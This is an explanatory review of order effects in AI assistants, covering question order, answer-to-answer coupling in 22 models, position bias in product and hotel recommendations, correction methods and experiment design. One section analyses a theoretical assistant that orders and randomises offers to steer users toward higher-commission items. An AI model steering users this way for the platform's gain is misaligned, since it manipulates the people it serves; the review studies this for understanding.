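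The prediction assumes that the assistant's questions determine the order in which she thinks about the matter. If she has been complaining about the laptop for weeks, she already has her reasons, and the order of two questions may have little effect.

### An assistant that steers

Banchio and colleagues show how question order could influence even a user who never gets tired and always applies the same rule. In their model, the user judges each group of items only by its average value to her. The full model also gives the assistant a motive, because each item has a value to the platform, such as a commission. The assistant knows those values but not the user's.

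The user has some protection because she always picks the group with the highest average. She can't end up with an item worth less to her than the average of the whole set. In the earlier example, the laptops were worth 10, 0, 7 and 5, an average of 5.5, so the right questions could lead her to the laptop worth 10 or the one worth 7, but not to the other two. The group she picks at each step is also at least as good, on average, as any she has turned down, so she has no reason during the conversation to regret an earlier answer.

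The most useful question for the platform is one that offers a specific laptop, "Do you want this one, or something else?" Suppose the platform earns most from the laptop worth 7 to the user. When the assistant offers that laptop, she compares 7 with 5, the average value of the other three, and accepts without learning that one of them was worth 10 to her.

An assistant that knew her tastes would need only this one question. Without that knowledge, it can easily make the wrong offer first. Here is another invented example:

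| Laptop | Commission | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 0 |
| B | $50 | 4 |
| C | $25 | 0 |
| D | $10 | 9 |

If the assistant offers B first, she compares B's value of 4 with 3, the average of the others, and takes B. If the assistant always starts with A, its most profitable laptop, she turns A down, which removes a laptop that is worthless to her from the "something else" group. When the assistant then offers B, she compares 4 with 4.5, the average of C and D, and says no. She ends up with D, and the platform earns $10 instead of $50.

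Always starting with B would work on this user, but not on one who likes C a little and D a lot. Banchio and colleagues prove that every fixed order fails badly for some possible user, and that the platform may then earn almost nothing compared with what it could have earned. Their solution is to pick the first offer at random, with more profitable items more likely to come up. The chances satisfy this equation for every item that might come first:

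*chance of offering the item first + chance of not doing so × (lowest commission ÷ the item's commission) = guaranteed share*

For the four laptops, this gives A a 45% chance of coming first, B 38% and C 17%, with a guaranteed share of about 50%. For the user in the table, the platform earns $50 when B comes first and $10 otherwise. Its average of about $25 is half of the $50 it could have earned by knowing her tastes. With *n* items, the guaranteed share is more than 1/(*n* − 1), which is a third for four laptops but only a ninth for ten.

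The assistant randomizes the order to benefit the platform. This user gets the laptop worth 9 to her if the assistant starts with A, but the one worth 4 if it starts with B. In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares a predictable assistant to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first, and argues that calls for full transparency should account for how fragile a predictable algorithm is. In the laptop example, though, that fragility hurts only the platform and benefits the user. This could change if the platform's values represented something like safety or a variety of sources instead of commissions.

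The best strategy also depends on whether the user can buy elsewhere. If she can, the assistant should sometimes show a list of at least three options and give every item some chance of appearing. If she will stay and takes whatever she sees at face value, the platform does best by showing only its most profitable item.

All of this assumes that the user judges "something else" by the average value of the other laptops. A real shopper can ask what those laptops are before she answers. Once she knows what each one is worth to her, she can turn down offers until she gets the best one, so the order of the offers no longer affects her choice.

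### Tests with chatbot users

Nobody appears to have randomised the order of a chatbot's questions and then measured what people chose. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) randomised which of two assistants participants used first, not the order of the questions. One was a standard assistant, and the other was designed to ask clarifying questions. Participants talked to each for at least three minutes and then said which they preferred.

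Neither the experiment on clarifying questions by Zheng and colleagues nor the steering experiment by Werner and colleagues isolated the effect of question order. The case for such an effect on chatbot users therefore rests on theory and on analogy with studies of suits and cars.

### How one answer affects the next

An assistant's own earlier answers can also affect what it writes, because they are part of the text it responds to. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured this in 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The study used six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 subjects, including chess, tomatoes, penguins and lawyers. Pairing the questions on each subject in both orders gave 3,600 pairs.

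Armstrong wrote the model's first answer for it. In one version of a conversation, the model had apparently said yes to "Is chess a sport?", and in the other it had said no. Armstrong then asked a different question, such as "Is chess mainly a hobby?", and recorded the model's probability of answering yes. The two versions were identical except for the one-word answer, so that word must have caused any difference. Armstrong calls the difference the *coupling*:

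*coupling = log-odds of a yes after answering yes − log-odds of a yes after answering no*

The log-odds of a yes are the natural logarithm of the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. They are 0 when the chance of a yes is 50%, 1.39 when it is 80%, and −1.39 when it is 20%. The earlier answer moves the later one towards it when the coupling is positive (assimilation) and away from it when the coupling is negative (contrast).

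Suppose a traveller asks an assistant "Is hotel A good value?" and then the same question about hotel B, or asks about B first. When a hotel comes first, the assistant says yes 70% of the time for A and 40% for B. The table shows two ways in which the answer about B might affect the answer about A, again with invented numbers:

| Chance of a yes for hotel A | Repetition | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
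| A comes first | 70% | 70% |
| A comes after a yes for B | 76% | 60% |
| A comes after a no for B | 56% | 80% |
| A comes second, overall | 64% | 72% |
| Coupling | +0.91 | −0.98 |

With repetition, the assistant repeats its previous answer 20% of the time and otherwise answers as if the question had come first. It says no to hotel B more often than yes, so coming second lowers hotel A's yes rate by 6 points, to 64% (0.4 × 76% + 0.6 × 56%). With contrast, hotel A looks worse after a good hotel and better after a poor one. These shifts almost cancel out, and A gains only 2 points by coming second.

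Coupling therefore measures how much the assistant's answer depends on how it answered the earlier question, whereas a question-order effect measures how much the answer depends on whether its question comes first or second. In the contrast column, the assistant's answer about A changes by 20 points depending on what it said about B, but an experiment that only swapped the questions would show almost no effect.

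### What the 22 models did

In 21 of the 22 models, changing the first answer shifted the probability of answering yes to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the very small Qwen3-0.6B, it shifted by 71 points. Both questions in each pair concerned the same subject, so the nearest equivalent for hotels would be "Is hotel A clean?" followed by "Is hotel A good value?"

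In 15 of the 22 models, the coupling was negative for most pairs, so a yes usually made the next yes less likely. Logic explains some of this, since calling a tomato a fruit is a good reason not to call it a vegetable next. But every model got the same questions, so the questions' logic can't explain why the share of pairs with positive coupling ranged from 12% in one model to 100% in another.

Post-training may be part of the reason. Armstrong compared three models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. The share of pairs with positive coupling fell from 63% to 44% in Qwen2.5-7B, from 74% to 52% in Qwen3-4B and from 93% to 48% in Mistral-7B. It was 12% in a later release of Qwen3-4B. Three models are too few to establish a general rule.

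A large coupling doesn't always change the answer the user reads. Raising an answer's probability from 50% to 91% adds about 2.3 to its log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.9%. For about two thirds of the pairs that Armstrong used to evaluate the instruction-following models, the model gave its answer to the second question a probability of at least 99% when asked that question alone. Many of the measured shifts would therefore have left the answer unchanged.

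Armstrong also looked for the source of the effect inside the models. A model represents each word it processes as a long list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "no" from the list for "yes" gives a direction that indicates which answer the model gave. Removing a single direction, shared across topics, from a range of the model's layers left at most 17% of the coupling, while removing a random direction left at least 75%. The models seem to represent their earlier answer in a similar way whatever the topic, but that representation affects their answers to later questions in different ways.

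Removing the trace is not yet a practical fix. Even in the gentlest version Armstrong tried, two of the Qwen3 models kept their original answers to only 60% and 66% of questions asked on their own. Some dependence on earlier answers is also desirable, since a user would not want an assistant to call a hotel noisy and then recommend it for a quiet weekend.

### The effect of the system prompt

A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. Armstrong's main experiment instructed the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey. For six models, Armstrong also tried a prompt that described the model as a helpful assistant. The table shows the share of pairs with positive coupling under each prompt:

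| Model | Survey respondent | Helpful assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 12% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 33% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 59% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 47% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 46% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 mostly moved away from its earlier answer when prompted as a survey respondent, and mostly towards it when prompted as an assistant. The prompt made a smaller difference to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and hardly any to the other three models.

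This makes it risky to apply results from a simulated survey to a shopping assistant, even one that runs on the same model. A company could also accidentally reverse the effect by rewriting its system prompt. The most useful results for an assistant come from testing the complete product with its deployed system prompt.

Armstrong inserted the first answers instead of letting the models generate them. A model might respond differently to an answer it would have given than to one it would almost never give. The models are also much weaker than the leading assistants of late 2026. Their answers were single words, with no explanation that could support or soften the earlier answer.

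### Auditing a model with the QQ equality

Kang tested whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the language model whose direction reversed in Armstrong's study, satisfies the QQ equality. Under this rule from opinion polls, the share of matching answers stays the same when two questions swap places. Of the 18 question pairs Kang used, ten came from old surveys, three were survey questions with the names changed, and five were new.

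For each order, Kang recorded the model's probability of each answer to the first question. Kang then placed each possible answer in the conversation in turn and recorded the probabilities for the second question. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the probability of each pair of answers. If the probability of a yes to hotel A is 70%, and the probability of a yes to hotel B after that is 52%, the probability of two yeses is 0.7 × 0.52 = 36.4%.

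Five of the 18 pairs passed, meaning the share of matching answers differed by no more than 2 points between the two orders. The other 13 failed. However, the model was nearly certain of most of its answers. In 17 of the 18 pairs, it gave one answer a probability above 99% in more than half of Kang's measurements.

Near-certain answers can pass the test trivially. Suppose an assistant is 99.9% sure that hotel A is good value and 99.9% sure that hotel B is, whichever it is asked about first. Its two answers match about 99.8% of the time in either order, so it passes, but so would any process that produced such confident answers. Three of Kang's five passes were pairs with almost no order effect for the equality to explain.

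Passing doesn't show that order had no effect, either. For one pair, the model said yes to both questions 39% of the time and no to both 61% of the time in one order. In the other order, it always said no to both. The two answers always matched each other, so the pair passed, even though the chance of a yes to each question differed by 39 percentage points between the orders.

The failures are also hard to interpret. For 13 of the pairs, the model had to answer with the letter A or B, and Kang tried each pair with the letters assigned both ways. In four pairs, swapping the letters turned a pass into a failure, or the reverse. In one pair from a 1997 survey, the share of matching answers differed between the two question orders by 56 points with one assignment of letters, and by 92 points in the opposite direction with the other. Some apparent question-order effects may therefore come from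 how the model handles the letters.

Kang tried telling the model to answer eight pairs like an average American adult in the year of the original survey, but this did not help much. The model still gave near-certain answers for seven pairs, and six pairs failed the test. In a pair from 1979, the gap between the two orders grew from less than 1 point to 100.

Kang recommends always swapping the labels, and checking that a model's answers vary enough before drawing conclusions from the equality. Asking the same model many times would not fully solve the problem, because its repeated answers vary only by chance, whereas the percentages in a poll come from many people with different opinions.

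Near-certainty also means that when question order flips a model's answer, it flips for almost everyone who asks the same questions in that order. In one of Kang's new pairs, the probability of a yes to one question was 99 points higher when that question came second. By contrast, a 7-point change in a poll, like the one in Clinton's rating, can alter the overall result even though most people would give the same answer in either order.

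Kang's audit covered only one small model, and neither Kang nor Armstrong asked a model to recommend anything. Armstrong cites Philippe Laban and colleagues, who found that models do worse when a user reveals a task over several turns instead of all at once. That could affect a traveller who mentions her budget, dates and dislike of noise in separate messages, but the finding doesn't show whether she would get a different hotel if she mentioned the noise before the budget.

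## Does the order in which an assistant reads the options change what it recommends?

It can, though the effect ranges from almost nothing to nearly total, depending on the model, the layout and how similar the options are. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which language models chose from shuffled lists. Only a few comparisons included people.

### How a set of options becomes a text

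A fast search program usually collects the candidates, such as ten laptops, and the language model then ranks them. The laptops have no natural order, but the software has to list them in one of about 3.6 million possible orders. If the ranking depended only on the laptops, it would be the same for every order.

The order of the options may change the recommendation partly because most language models process text from start to finish. What the model computes about the third laptop can draw on the first two, but not the reverse. Order also often carries meaning in the text that models learn from, since people tend to put important items first. The same may be true of an assistant's candidate list, if the search program puts the most relevant pages at the top. A model that gives some weight to position is then using real information. Shuffling the list removes that information, so any remaining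 effect of position is bias.

In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) measured how much a model's rankings depend on the order in which it reads the options. They gave three small open-weight models a user's history and 25 films or books to rank, listing the items in 20 different orders. They read each ranking from the model's probabilities, so the same text always produced the same ranking and any differences came from the order. On average, two rankings of the same list disagreed on about 15% to 21% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset, or about 45 to 63 of the 300 pairs in a list of 25.

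### Hotels, headphones and a product grid

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, asked twelve models to recommend one hotel from sets of five invented hotels. The main experiment used 3,024 sets per model. The researchers randomised each hotel's price, guest rating and other features, and separately randomised its position in the list.

Compared with the first hotel, the models recommended the second 2.1 percentage points less often, the third 2.4, the fourth 3.6 and the fifth 3.7. An even split would be 20% each, so the models recommended the first hotel about 22% of the time and the last about 19%. Position mattered far less than guest rating or price. Raising the rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased a hotel's chance of being recommended by 31.6 points, and raising the price from $129 to $249 a night reduced it by 30.

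The price result can be used to express the effect of position in dollars. A loss of 30 points over $120 is 0.25 points per dollar. The first hotel led the other four by an average of 2.9 points, so being read first was worth about as much as a discount of $12 a night.

Most of the twelve models were nearly neutral, but gemini-2.0-flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. That bias alone adds about 2 points to the twelve-model average, which is most of the overall effect. The models mentioned position in at most 0.7% of the reasons they gave for their choices.

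*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) reports a shopping audit in which models chose between two products with the same rating and specifications. One product usually carried an extra marketing sentence, and the researchers raised that product's price step by step to measure how much the sentence was worth. Each product came first half the time, so the first product would be chosen in about 50% of trials if order had no effect. In the main set of tests, GPT-4o chose the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. The share rose to about 65% when the marketing sentence had little influence.

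When the two products differed only in position, every model in the audit took the first one almost every time. For the models that were highly sensitive to price, this advantage disappeared once the first product cost about 3% more, so position acted as a tiebreaker. Being listed first was worth 14% of the price for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B hardly compared the products at all, taking the first one in about 97% of all its trials.

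The best place is not always the first. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed three models a shop page with eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products and randomly varied prices, ratings and labels such as "Sponsored". Their estimates imply the following shares for each place if all eight products were identical, when an even split would be 12.5%:

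| Model | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| | Bottom | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| | Bottom | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| | Bottom | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

All three models favoured the top row but differed in which columns they favoured. The top left corner was by far the best position with GPT-4.1 but slightly worse than average with Claude Sonnet 4, so a shop could not choose one position for a product that was best for every model.

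The models still favoured certain positions when Allouah and colleagues gave them the same information as a plain ranked list, so the page's visual design was not the main cause of the bias. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product in the list, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. The direction of the bias can also change between versions of a model. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row of the page, and the official release favoured the top. These models date from 2025, so the positions they favoured matter less now than how much they differed.

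### Separating position from labels

As Kang's audit showed, letter labels can also affect a model's answers. If B always comes before C, a preference for the letter looks the same as a preference for the position. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, separated the two by shuffling the letters as well as the options. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as countries, and asked whether the second or the third was closer to the first. Half the prompts listed the second set's label before the third's, and half reversed the labels.

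Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model picks B over C 90% of the time when B comes first and 60% of the time when C comes first. Averaged over the two orders, it picks B 75% of the time and the first option 65% of the time (90% when B is first and 40% when C is first), so it favours both the letter B and the first position. A researcher who always listed B first would see only the 90% and might attribute all of it to position.

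GPT-4 had both biases. It chose the first option 63.2% of the time and chose B over C 74.3% of the time. Replacing the letters with symbols such as % and * increased the position bias, raising the first option's share from 53.6% to 73.4%. These results come from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and are now mainly of historical interest, but the same confusion can arise in any test that labels its options.

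Buecheler and colleagues asked models to answer "Left" or "Right", so their figures may include some preference for the word "Left". In their main hotel experiment, Baig and colleagues assigned hotel names at random and had the models answer with a name. They also planned a test with lettered hotels, but none of the models returned the probabilities it required.

### Are models more biased than people?

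The most direct comparison comes from Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. They had 17 models and 30 people choose between the same 50 pairs of products. The models viewed the two products in separate browser tabs. In further tests, the researchers gave the models pairs with equal ratings, and then pairs with equal ratings and prices. The table shows the first product's advantage over the second in percentage points, for five of the models and for people:

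| | Original products | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.0 | +92.7 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | −10.5 | −47.4 |
| GPT-4o | −10.0 | −26.5 | −39.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | −53.6 | −42.7 |
| People | +4.0 | — | — |

The order effect in people was small and not statistically significant, but 30 people are too few to rule out a moderate one. With the original products, only four of the 17 models had a significant order effect. When the products had equal ratings, 13 did, and 12 of those favoured the product they had viewed second. For most models, position mattered more when the products were harder to tell apart. The same might be true of people, but they were not tested on products with equal ratings.

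GPT-4o favoured the first product in the audit by Buecheler and colleagues but the second product in this one. Their audit put both products in one prompt, whereas this one had the model move between tabs. This suggests that position bias depends on the layout as well as the model, and that a bias found in one interface may even reverse in another.

Other evidence suggests that product order can influence people more than models. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and compared them with field data on human shoppers. The models examined more products than people did, and a low ranking reduced their chance of inspecting a product less than it did for people. Unlike people, however, the models were least likely to inspect products in the middle. Position affected their final choice mainly when they used little reasoning effort. More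 effort reduced the disadvantage for middle products in every model that showed one.

These findings are compatible. People often choose the top product because they never look at the others, as the Expedia data suggested. That explanation doesn't apply to a model that receives all the products at once, but the model may still use position to break a tie.

Models seem more sensitive than people to several other features of how a choice is presented. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Manuel Cherep, Pattie Maes and Nikhil Singh in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Fourteen models played a game in which they paid to uncover hidden prizes and then chose a basket. People accepted a preselected basket about 88% of the time, and several models did so 99 to 100%. When the game highlighted unhelpful information,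 people used it 57% of the time and most models 83 to 100%. The study did not vary the order of a list, so it doesn't measure position bias.

If popular items move up the list, order effects can build, because a higher position can bring an item more recommendations and move it higher still. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, using 13 models and 48 newly written songs. Agents with different invented tastes took turns choosing four titles, reading the lyrics and deciding which songs to recommend. Some saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. Even with the titles in random order, seeing these counts shifted recommendations away from what agents of the same model chose independently. Sorting the titles by popularity made the shift larger in 12 of the 13 models, but the prompt also told the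 agents about the sorting, so position was not the only change.

Hashemi and colleagues measured how far choices shifted from those made independently. When the order was random, the models' choices shifted about nine times as far as people's had in a well-known 2006 experiment, and when the order followed popularity, about four times as far. The comparison is rough because the people listened to different songs, chose which to download and saw a different layout. When the order was random, position itself had little effect on most of the models and more on people, so the models' stronger herding is not evidence of a stronger position bias.

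### How much of the bias reaches the user?

A biased model changes what people buy only if its bias survives two steps. The order of the candidate list has to change the reply, and the reply has to change the user's choice. When the assistant lists the same products either way, the effect of the first step on the second is a simple product:

*passed-on effect = rise in the chance of being listed first × gain from being listed first*

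Suppose that reading a laptop first makes an assistant 10 percentage points more likely to list it first. In the e-book experiment, first place in a chat assistant's list was worth about 7 points. In 1,000 conversations, the laptop would then head the list 100 more times, and users would choose it about seven more times. The passed-on effect is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 points. (Using the 8.5-point gap between first place and an average later place instead gives 0.85.)

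More gets through when the candidate order decides which products the user sees at all. In the table, only the 7 points comes from an experiment, and the other numbers are invented:

| What the assistant does | What being read first adds | Value of that place to the laptop | Passed-on effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the same three laptops in a different order | 10 points to the chance of being listed first | 7 points | 0.7 points |
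| Picks three laptops out of ten | 10 points to the chance of being listed | 33 points, if the three share all purchases equally | 3.3 points |
| Names one laptop, which 60% of users buy | 10 points to the chance of being named | 60 points | 6 points |
| Buys one laptop without asking | 10 points to the chance of being bought | 100 points | 10 points |

An assistant that recommends a single product therefore passes on most of its bias, and an agent that buys without asking the user passes on all of it. The hotel audit, where each model recommended one hotel, is closest to the third row. If 60% of travellers followed the advice, gemini-2.0-flash's 26-point bias would change bookings by about 16 points, and the panel's average bias of 2.9 points would change them by less than 2 points.

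The first row also assumes that the assistant doesn't argue harder for whatever it lists first. Even 0.7 points could matter to a manufacturer if a search program returns the same laptop first in millions of conversations, because the same company gets the advantage every time.

### Corrections and their costs

Telling a model to disregard order does not work well. Allouah and colleagues added an instruction to ignore position, but the effects largely remained. Brucks and Toubia told GPT-4 that they had randomised the order, but it still chose the first option 63.8% of the time. The same kind of statement led Llama 3.1 to favour the second option instead.

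**Averaging over orders** is more effective. The software shuffles the candidates, asks the model to rank them again, and combines the rankings. Three orders (ABC, BCA and CAB) are enough to put each of three laptops in every position once, and ten laptops take ten orders. Brucks and Toubia took the majority answer across 32 versions of each question, and the preference for an arbitrary option fell to 50.0%, the rate an unbiased model would produce. But averaging can't recover a preference that the model doesn't express. If a model always picks the first of two laptops, asking in both orders gives each laptop one vote.

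**Repeated selection** asks the model for the best candidate, removes it, shuffles the rest and asks again until none are left. Bito and colleagues compared this with averaging and with a calibration method, which first measures how position affects the model's choices and then corrects for it. These are their results for one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, ranking 25 films:

| Method | Readings of the list | Pairs that flip between two orders | Relevant film in the top five |
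|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 18% | 55.6% |
| Averaging | 3 | 13% | 54.8% |
| Repeated selection | 25 | 9% | 56.3% |
| Calibration | Up to 10, plus setup | 44% | 59.2% |

Repeated selection halved the inconsistency, but it took 25 readings, which had to be done one after another. It hardly changed how often the model found a relevant film.

Calibration found relevant films most often and gave the different input positions a more equal chance of reaching the top five. But its rankings changed almost as much between input orders as random rankings would, which would flip 50% of pairs. Treating every position equally on average is therefore not enough, because random selection would also do that while recommending a different laptop each time the same user asked.

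When **scoring items one at a time**, the model reads the user's request with a single laptop, scores it, and starts afresh with the next. Software then sorts the scores. The model never sees two laptops together, so their order can't affect the scores. Ten laptops need ten readings, but these are short and can run at the same time. The drawback is that the model can't compare laptops directly. If it gives four of them 8 out of 10, the software needs another way to order them, and keeping the original order would bring back the position effect.

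The order of information within each description can still matter. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues found in *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* that some search models do worse when the relevant information comes late in a passage. A laptop whose page gives its weight in the last line could rank below one whose page gives it in the first, even when the model scores each one separately.

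More reasoning can also help, as Wadi and Ma found, but it can be expensive. According to Dolan, the nudge study's researchers estimated that agents with enough reasoning to resist nudges could cost 30 to 100 times as much as standard ones. An assistant could save money by using extra reasoning or repeated readings only when the leading candidates are close, which is when position tends to matter most. None of these methods lets an assistant recommend a laptop that the search program failed to return.

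## How can an experiment isolate an order effect?

To isolate an order effect, researchers have to assign the order at random and keep everything else the same. Keeping everything else the same is harder with an AI assistant, because it writes new text every time. Researchers can solve this by having the assistant describe each product once, saving the descriptions, and shuffling them.

Suppose researchers want to measure how position affects the choice among four pairs of wireless headphones, A, B, C and D, which cost between $30 and $60. Each participant opens a chat page and asks for headphones for commuting. The assistant replies with a neutral opening sentence, the four saved descriptions in a random order, and a request to choose one by clicking on its description. One in 50 participants wins, by lottery, the headphones they chose plus the rest of a $60 budget in cash.

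Salvi and colleagues randomized which book came first in their e-book experiment. Here, the researchers randomize all four positions, so they can also measure the effect of being placed second, third or last.

### Keeping everything except the order fixed

Several things tend to change along with the order when an assistant writes freely, and each could pass for an order effect:

| What changes | How it could mislead | How to hold it fixed |
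|---|---|---|
| Which products appear | A faces weaker rivals in some replies | Show everyone the same four products |
| Length | The first product gets a paragraph and the last gets a line | Make every description about 40 words long |
| Praise | The first product gets warmer language | Remove superlatives and comparisons |
| A "top pick" label | The label always goes to the first product | Leave it out, or assign it by a separate lottery |
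| Numbering | People may like the number 1 or find it easier to remember | Use product names, without numbers or letters |
| Time on screen | The reply appears word by word, so people see the first product for longer | Show the whole reply at once |

The model should write each description in a separate conversation, from that product's specifications alone. If it writes all four together, it may use a phrase such as "a cheaper alternative to the pair above", which stops making sense after shuffling. Before the experiment, other people can read each description by itself and rate how enthusiastic it sounds. Researchers can then rewrite any that stand out.

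Experiments on models have taken similar precautions. Cherep and colleagues removed bundles, multi-packs and products with terms such as "top-rated" in their titles. Baig and colleagues described every hotel as a four-star hotel near the city center and gave each one a neutral name, such as Hotel Arden.

If researchers also assigned the "top pick" label at random, with each of the four products equally likely to get it wherever it appears in the list, they could measure the effects of the label and the position separately. They could also check whether the label has a larger effect in first place than in last.

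An experiment should keep some differences between positions. On a small screen, people have to scroll to reach the last product, and that effort is part of being last. But the layout needs to be the same for everyone, which is easiest if they all use the same kind of device. Fong and colleagues required desktop computers for their shopping experiment, although some participants still had to scroll.

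Fixed descriptions make the chat less realistic. The experiment measures the effect of position alone, without the arguments an assistant might normally add for the product it lists first.

### Choosing the orders

Four products can appear in 24 orders. The simplest method is to pick one of the 24 at random for each participant, but in a small study this can put some products in a given position more often than others. With 12 participants, there is about a one in eight chance that at least one product never comes first. *Example food*, a guide to taste testing, recommends against random serving orders for this reason. The problem fades as the study grows. With 2,400 participants, each product would come first about 600 times, usually give or take about 20.

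A **Latin square** guarantees balance with only four orders. Each product appears once in each row and once in each column, so it takes every position equally often. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* gives two examples for four items. Each row is one order:

| Plain Latin square | Williams design |
|---|---|
| A B C D | A B C D |
| B C D A | B D A C |
| C D A B | C A D B |
| D A B C | D C B A |

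In the plain square, B comes immediately after A in three of the four orders. If A is so good that whatever follows it looks poor, the results will make B seem less appealing than it is. The **Williams design** avoids this because each product comes immediately after each of the others exactly once. The design needs one square for an even number of products and two for an odd number, according to Wang, Wang and Gong's *The Construction of a Williams Design and Randomization in Cross-Over Clinical Trials*.

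Researchers developed these designs for trials in which each patient receives several treatments in turn, and one treatment may still be acting when the next begins. People also read the products in a list one after another, so the same squares work for product lists.

With four products and thousands of participants, researchers can use all 24 possible orders instead of the four in a Latin square. They divide participants into blocks of 24 and give each person in a block a different order. Every product then takes every position equally often, and comes immediately after each of the others in six of the 24 orders. Latin squares are more useful for long lists. Ten options have too many possible orders to use them all, so *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) used ten-by-ten squares to test how 17 language models chose between ten pieces of culturally distinct advice. It found that order had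 a negligible effect on those models.

### What to estimate

The results of the headphone experiment would fill a table like this one, with invented numbers. Each cell gives the share of people who chose a product when it was in that position:

| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 20% | 18% | 20% |
| B | 36% | 31% | 29% | 32% |
| C | 18% | 14% | 12% | 17% |
| D | 37% | 31% | 29% | 31% |
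| **Average** | **29%** | **24%** | **22%** | **25%** |

The **first-versus-last difference** is 5 percentage points for A and 4 points on average. It is easy to understand but leaves out the middle of the list.

The **average effect of each position** is the difference between the bottom row and an even split of 25%. First place raises the share by 4 percentage points, second place lowers it by 1, third place lowers it by 3, and last place makes no difference. Comparing only first and last place would miss that the third position is the weakest. Averaging over the four products also cancels out differences in their popularity, because each product appears equally often in each position.

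The **share of people whose choice would change** is a different quantity, and the table can't show it. A's share rises from 20% in last place to 25% in first. That would happen if 5% of people switched to A when it moved to the top and nobody switched away. It would also happen if 25% switched to A and 20% switched away, for instance because they distrust whatever an assistant puts first.

This is a limit of any *between-person design*, in which each participant sees only one order. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that even unlimited data from such an experiment can't identify the share of people a change affects negatively, except in extreme cases. The data can only set bounds. For the people who would choose A in last place but not in first, the bounds are:

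*smallest possible share = share choosing A when last − share choosing A when first (or 0, if this is negative)*

*largest possible share = share choosing A when last, or share not choosing A when first, whichever is smaller*

Here the share of people who switch away from A is at least 0 and at most 20%, the smaller of 20% and 75%. The share who switch towards A must be 5 points higher, so between 5% and 45% of people in total would make a different decision about A.

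Information about participants can narrow this range. Suppose a questionnaire before the chat shows that a quarter of them want the longest battery life, which is A's strong point. In that group, 74% choose A when it is last and 88% when it is first. Among everyone else, the figures are 2% and 4%, so the overall shares are still 20% and 25%. When A moves from last to first, at most 12% of the battery group can switch away from it, since only 12% don't choose it when it is first. At most 2% of the other group can, since only 2% choose it when it is last. The limit across all participants is therefore 4.5%, which puts the share whose decision about A would change between 5% and 14%.

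Researchers could instead show the same person the same headphones twice, in different orders. However, some people would change their answer even if the order stayed the same. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues repeated eight prominent studies in which people chose between options with randomly varied features, and found that a large part of the variation in answers was effectively random noise. In a 2025 talk of the same title, King recommended adding one repeated question to new surveys to measure this noise.

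Some participants would see the list of headphones twice in the same order, and others would see it in two different orders. If 18% change their choice when the order stays the same and 22% change it when the order changes, the new order accounts for only about 4 points. Without the same-order group, a researcher might attribute all 22% to position. Even this design will miss some people affected by order, because participants who remember their first choice may repeat it to be consistent.

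### A model of the choice

A *conditional logit* is a standard statistical model for choices from a list. It gives each product a score for its appeal and each position a score for its advantage, and estimates both from all the choices together:

*chance of choosing product j in position k = exp(aⱼ + gₖ) ÷ sum of exp(a + g) over all four products in the list*

Here *aⱼ* is the appeal of product *j* and *gₖ* is the effect of position *k*. Only differences between scores matter, so researchers set the scores of the last position and one product to 0. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) uses the same kind of model, with the last position as the baseline, to study how language models choose between software tools.

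Suppose the estimate for first place is 0.21. Since exp(0.21) is about 1.23, a product in first place is 1.23 times as likely to be chosen as an equally appealing product in last place. The gain in percentage points depends on how popular the product already is. If the second and third positions also score 0 and the three rival products are equally appealing, the model gives:

| Product | Share in last place | Share in first place | Gain |
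|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 2.0% | 2.6% | 0.6 points |
| Fairly popular | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| Very popular | 50% | 57% | 7 points |
| Nearly everyone's favourite | 90% | 92.3% | 2.3 points |

Without the model, a researcher who saw gains of 0.6 and 7 points might conclude that position works differently for the two products, when a single coefficient explains both.

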